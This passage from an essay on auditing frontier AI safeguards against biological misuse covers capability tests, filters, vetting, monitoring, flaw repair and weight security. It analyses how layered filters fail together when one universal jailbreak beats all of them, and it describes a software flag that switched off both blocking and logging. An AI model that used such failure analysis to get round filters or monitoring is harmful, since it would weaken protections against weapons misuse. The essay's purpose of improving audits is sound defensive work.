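The intervals follow an observation by Gomez and colleagues that findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing jailbreaks, while findings about security systems last longer. Annual audits are the professional baseline for high-risk areas in other industries. More frequent audits take more time from the people who run the safeguards.

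The testing audit shows why the auditor's skills matter as much as the standard. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It considered the risk minimal in both cases. An auditor could find the late tests by checking dates, but would have to know how researchers test models to notice the missing techniques. The second fault is more worrying, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities makes the model look safer than it is.

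An auditor of filters has to track which version each test covered. Anthropic's ASL-3 report includes results from a large campaign in which people attacked earlier versions of the company's filters, along with automated tests and further attacks on the versions Anthropic was about to release. If a company relies on results from earlier versions, the auditor should check how much the filters have changed since.

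An auditor checking vetting may learn little from asking the company's own staff. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people could use Anthropic's models through the contractors' platforms, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models, and that an attacker could probably have got a job with one. An auditor who read only Anthropic's own application files would have missed this. Sending someone with a false identity to apply for a job at a vendor would have been a much better test.

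Outsiders can learn very little about monitoring from what companies publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't work out what share of attempts it caught. An auditor who stages 50 attempts and sees the company catch 45 has at least a rough estimate of that share.

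A company can also meet a repair deadline with a superficial fix. It might block the exact wording of a reported jailbreak within an hour but leave the underlying technique usable. Gomez and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify that a repair addresses the root cause rather than the particular prompts that got through.

The result of the weights audit depends on which thieves the standard covers. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. A company could have passed an audit against that version even if a skilled employee could steal its weights. The EU's code closes this gap by requiring developers to consider theft by their own staff.

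In an illustrative plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days each for auditing a capability test and a filter, and 80 days for auditing incident response. If each of the six audits takes 80 to 100 days, one round would take 480 to 600 days of work, or between two and three people working for a year. The plan is for an audit department inside the company, so outsiders would probably need longer because they would have to learn how the company works.

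### Who needs to see what

The public, the auditor and the regulator use the results for different purposes, and most of the secrets need to go no further than the auditor:

| Practice | The public | The auditor | The regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Who tested the model, how hard they tried, and the general result | All results, with dangerous answers shown only to qualified biologists | The full report, with dangerous answers available for inspection on site |
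| Filtering | Which products the filters cover, the share of attacks they miss together, and any long outage | Settings, logs and a way to attack the filters | Every gap in coverage, how long it lasted and how many people could use it |
| Vetting for special access | Who can qualify, and how many people have weaker filters | Application files, including names | Failures in the sample, and names where somebody misused access |
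| Monitoring and bans | How many accounts the company closed for this reason, and how quickly | Case files and the rules that trigger an alert | Serious cases, missed deadlines and the share of staged attempts caught |
| Response to reported flaws | How many serious flaws outsiders reported, and the time taken to fix them | How each attack works, and the results of retests | Any serious flaw still open, as soon as the auditor knows of it |
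| Protection of weights | Which kinds of thief the company means to stop, and the auditor's conclusion | Access lists, system designs and the result of the attempted theft | Weaknesses, repairs and deadlines |

The public columns contain almost nothing that would help an attacker. The exception is a flaw or outage that the company hasn't repaired, which it can reasonably keep private until it has. But the public needs to know the scope of each audit, because "the filters passed" is misleading if the auditor didn't examine the contractors' platforms.

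The regulator may have to order a repair, so along with the auditor's conclusions it needs an unredacted account of the failures, which the Illinois law doesn't guarantee.

### Three filters that fail together

The filter standard in the example allows each filter to miss 10% of dangerous requests. That sounds like a lot, but the company has three filters, and a request succeeds only if it gets past all of them. If each filter fails independently of the others, the share that gets through is

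0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 2% of attempts use a technique that defeats all three filters at once, and that each filter still misses 10% overall. The shared technique accounts for 2 percentage points of each filter's misses. The other 8 points come from the remaining 98% of attempts, where each filter therefore misses 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8.2%. If those other failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

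0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2.05%.

That is some twenty times as many. These numbers are invented, but the audits of the individual filters would look exactly the same in both cases:

| Out of 10,000 dangerous requests | Independent failures | One shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by the request filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the answer filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the conversation filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
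| Missed by all three | 10 | About 205 |

Three auditors could each test one filter, find that it meets the standard, and report this accurately. A regulator who multiplied their results together would still underestimate the problem by a factor of twenty. The average also hides the differences between attackers, because anyone who has the shared technique gets through every time and can give it to others.

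This mistake is easy to fix. One auditor sends the same requests through all three filters and counts how many get past all of them. With 500 requests, the auditor would expect about 10 to succeed if the filters share the weakness, and probably none or one if they don't. But the requests have to include the technique that works against all three filters, and an auditor who hasn't heard of it will wrongly conclude that the filters don't share a weakness.

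Anthropic's February report has a section on evidence about highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any request, and on how the company fixes them. Such a jailbreak may well defeat several filters for the same reason, especially if the company trained the filters on similar examples.

The contractors' gap was a failure shared by two of the six practices. Constantin reports that a single software flag, which Anthropic intended only for internal use, switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous content, so monitoring could not serve as a backup for the filters. Vendors had also vetted these contractors poorly, so a third safeguard was weak where the first two were missing.

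To find out what had happened, Anthropic had to use one of its models to search the raw transcripts of everything people had written on the platforms. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the past, although the search depended on one model's ability to recognise dangerous biology.

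Separate audits could have found the flag if the filter auditor had looked for every setting that disables a filter and checked what else each one disables. An auditor hired only to measure how many requests a filter misses would have had no reason to do this.

### What the six audits leave open

The most important question the audits leave open is what the model can do. An auditor can confirm that biologists tested the right version with good methods, but somebody still has to judge whether the results mean that a determined person could make a weapon with the model's help. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 doesn't cross its threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

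The judgement also depends on how the company words its threshold. According to Constantin, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help but concludes that they don't meet the new definition. There are reasonable arguments for either wording, and an audit of filters or locks wouldn't show which is right.

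*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside analysis of the next model, objects that Anthropic based its assessment of chemical and biological risk largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no independent assessment. It argues that an assessor would need answers to follow-up questions and all the non-public data behind the judgement. Such an assessment is research into one model's abilities, like METR's review of the section on automated research. METR thought that section did not adequately support its conclusion.

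A better model can raise the risk while every audit result stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. If the imaginary company kept its safeguards the same for a new model that knew more biology, its filters might still miss 10%, but each answer that got through would be more useful to an attacker.

The audits also cannot show that the company has thought of every threat. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now believes there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

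A risk report can also omit whole subjects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) points out that hacking has no chapter or formal rating in Anthropic's report, although it was the biggest reason for the changes since February. This could matter for the biological claim, because a model that is good at hacking might help somebody steal an unfiltered copy of itself or of another model. Mowshowitz also finds the omission odd. Discussing Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could do harm, he objects more generally that preparing for eight named dangers shows little about how a company would cope with one it didn't expect. His objection applies at least as well to human attackers, who can choose a route because the company has overlooked it.

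Safeguards can also interfere with each other without sharing a flaw. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which investigators could not determine an incident's cause because the company had deleted the relevant conversations under its normal retention rules. A privacy auditor might have praised the same rules. Likewise, if the imaginary company makes its filters stricter, more laboratories will ask for special access, and the vetting team may start to rush. The filter auditor would record an improvement, and nobody would connect it with the mistakes that the vetting auditor found six months later.

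Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose that 50 people a year make one serious attempt each to get help with a weapon, and that one in 1,000 of those who succeed goes on to build a weapon they could not otherwise have built. If the filters fail independently, the yearly risk is

50 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

With the shared weakness, it is about one in 1,000. The filter audits help estimate only one of the three numbers in this calculation. The number of attempts comes from intelligence about attackers, and the last figure comes from a judgement about biology that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if everybody agreed on all three, one reader might call a yearly risk of one in 20,000 low while another found it intolerable for a weapon that could kill millions. Better evidence won't settle that disagreement, because it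 is about how much danger people should have to accept.

### A short report that joins the audits

The obvious remedy is to add a short overall report based on the six audits. One body would write it, state whether the original claim holds, and take responsibility for the whole conclusion. Under the FRONTIER Act, that body would be the licensed verifier. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills.

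How well this would work depends on what the lead body does. If it only collects the results, it will report six passes and a favourable conclusion, and repeat the mistake about the three filters with more authority. To catch that mistake, it has to test the complete system itself. It could trace a request to the model through the filters, the monitoring and the ban, as HSE wanted offshore operators to test everything from the gas detector to the valve.

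To find a missing route such as the contractors' platforms, the lead body would need a list of routes that doesn't come from the people who run the filters. It could, for example, subtract the number of exchanges that the filters processed from the number that the company's computers produced. If the company keeps both counts, a difference of 133 million over 11 months ought to stand out. This wouldn't help with a stolen copy of the model, which would run on somebody else's computers.

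The remedy is weakest on the model's abilities. A lead body can't work out what the model can do from the six audits, so it has to either hire biologists to study the model or admit that it is relying on the company's judgement. Either would be better than the present situation, where someone who reads a favourable filter audit might assume that somebody else has checked the model's abilities. For threats that nobody has thought of, the top-level report can do little more than list the routes already considered and invite others to add to them.

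Making one body answerable at least gives each of these tasks to someone. But that body needs something to lose if it is wrong. It isn't really answerable if the company chose it, no one can sue it and no regulator ever checks it.

The lead body also has to see enough of each audit to notice how they fit together. This loses part of the benefit of splitting the report, which was that each auditor learned only a few of the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting the exposure by having the company's head of internal audit, who reports to the board, coordinate outside specialists. She can keep the most sensitive material to a few people or even to herself. The board would see how the audits fit together, but the regulator would be relying on an employee of the company it regulates. A regulator could more easily trust a small outside team that read the same material on the company's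 premises.

Expertise in auditing doesn't entitle the lead body to decide how much risk the public should bear. In the top-level report, it could instead estimate the residual risk, with a range of uncertainty, and compare that estimate with a limit set by a legislature or regulator. No such limit exists for frontier models, so for now whoever signs the report also has to choose the limit.

Keeping the report current would be difficult too. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when they no longer do. Suppose that each of the six practices has a 10% chance of changing materially in any month. After three months, the chance that all six are still as the auditors found them is

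0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%.

A top-level report written once a year would therefore usually depend on at least one audit that had lapsed. When an audit lapses, the lead body has to get the changed practice checked again and work out whether the original claim still holds, but it doesn't have to repeat all six audits. Until then, the regulator should treat that claim as unproven.
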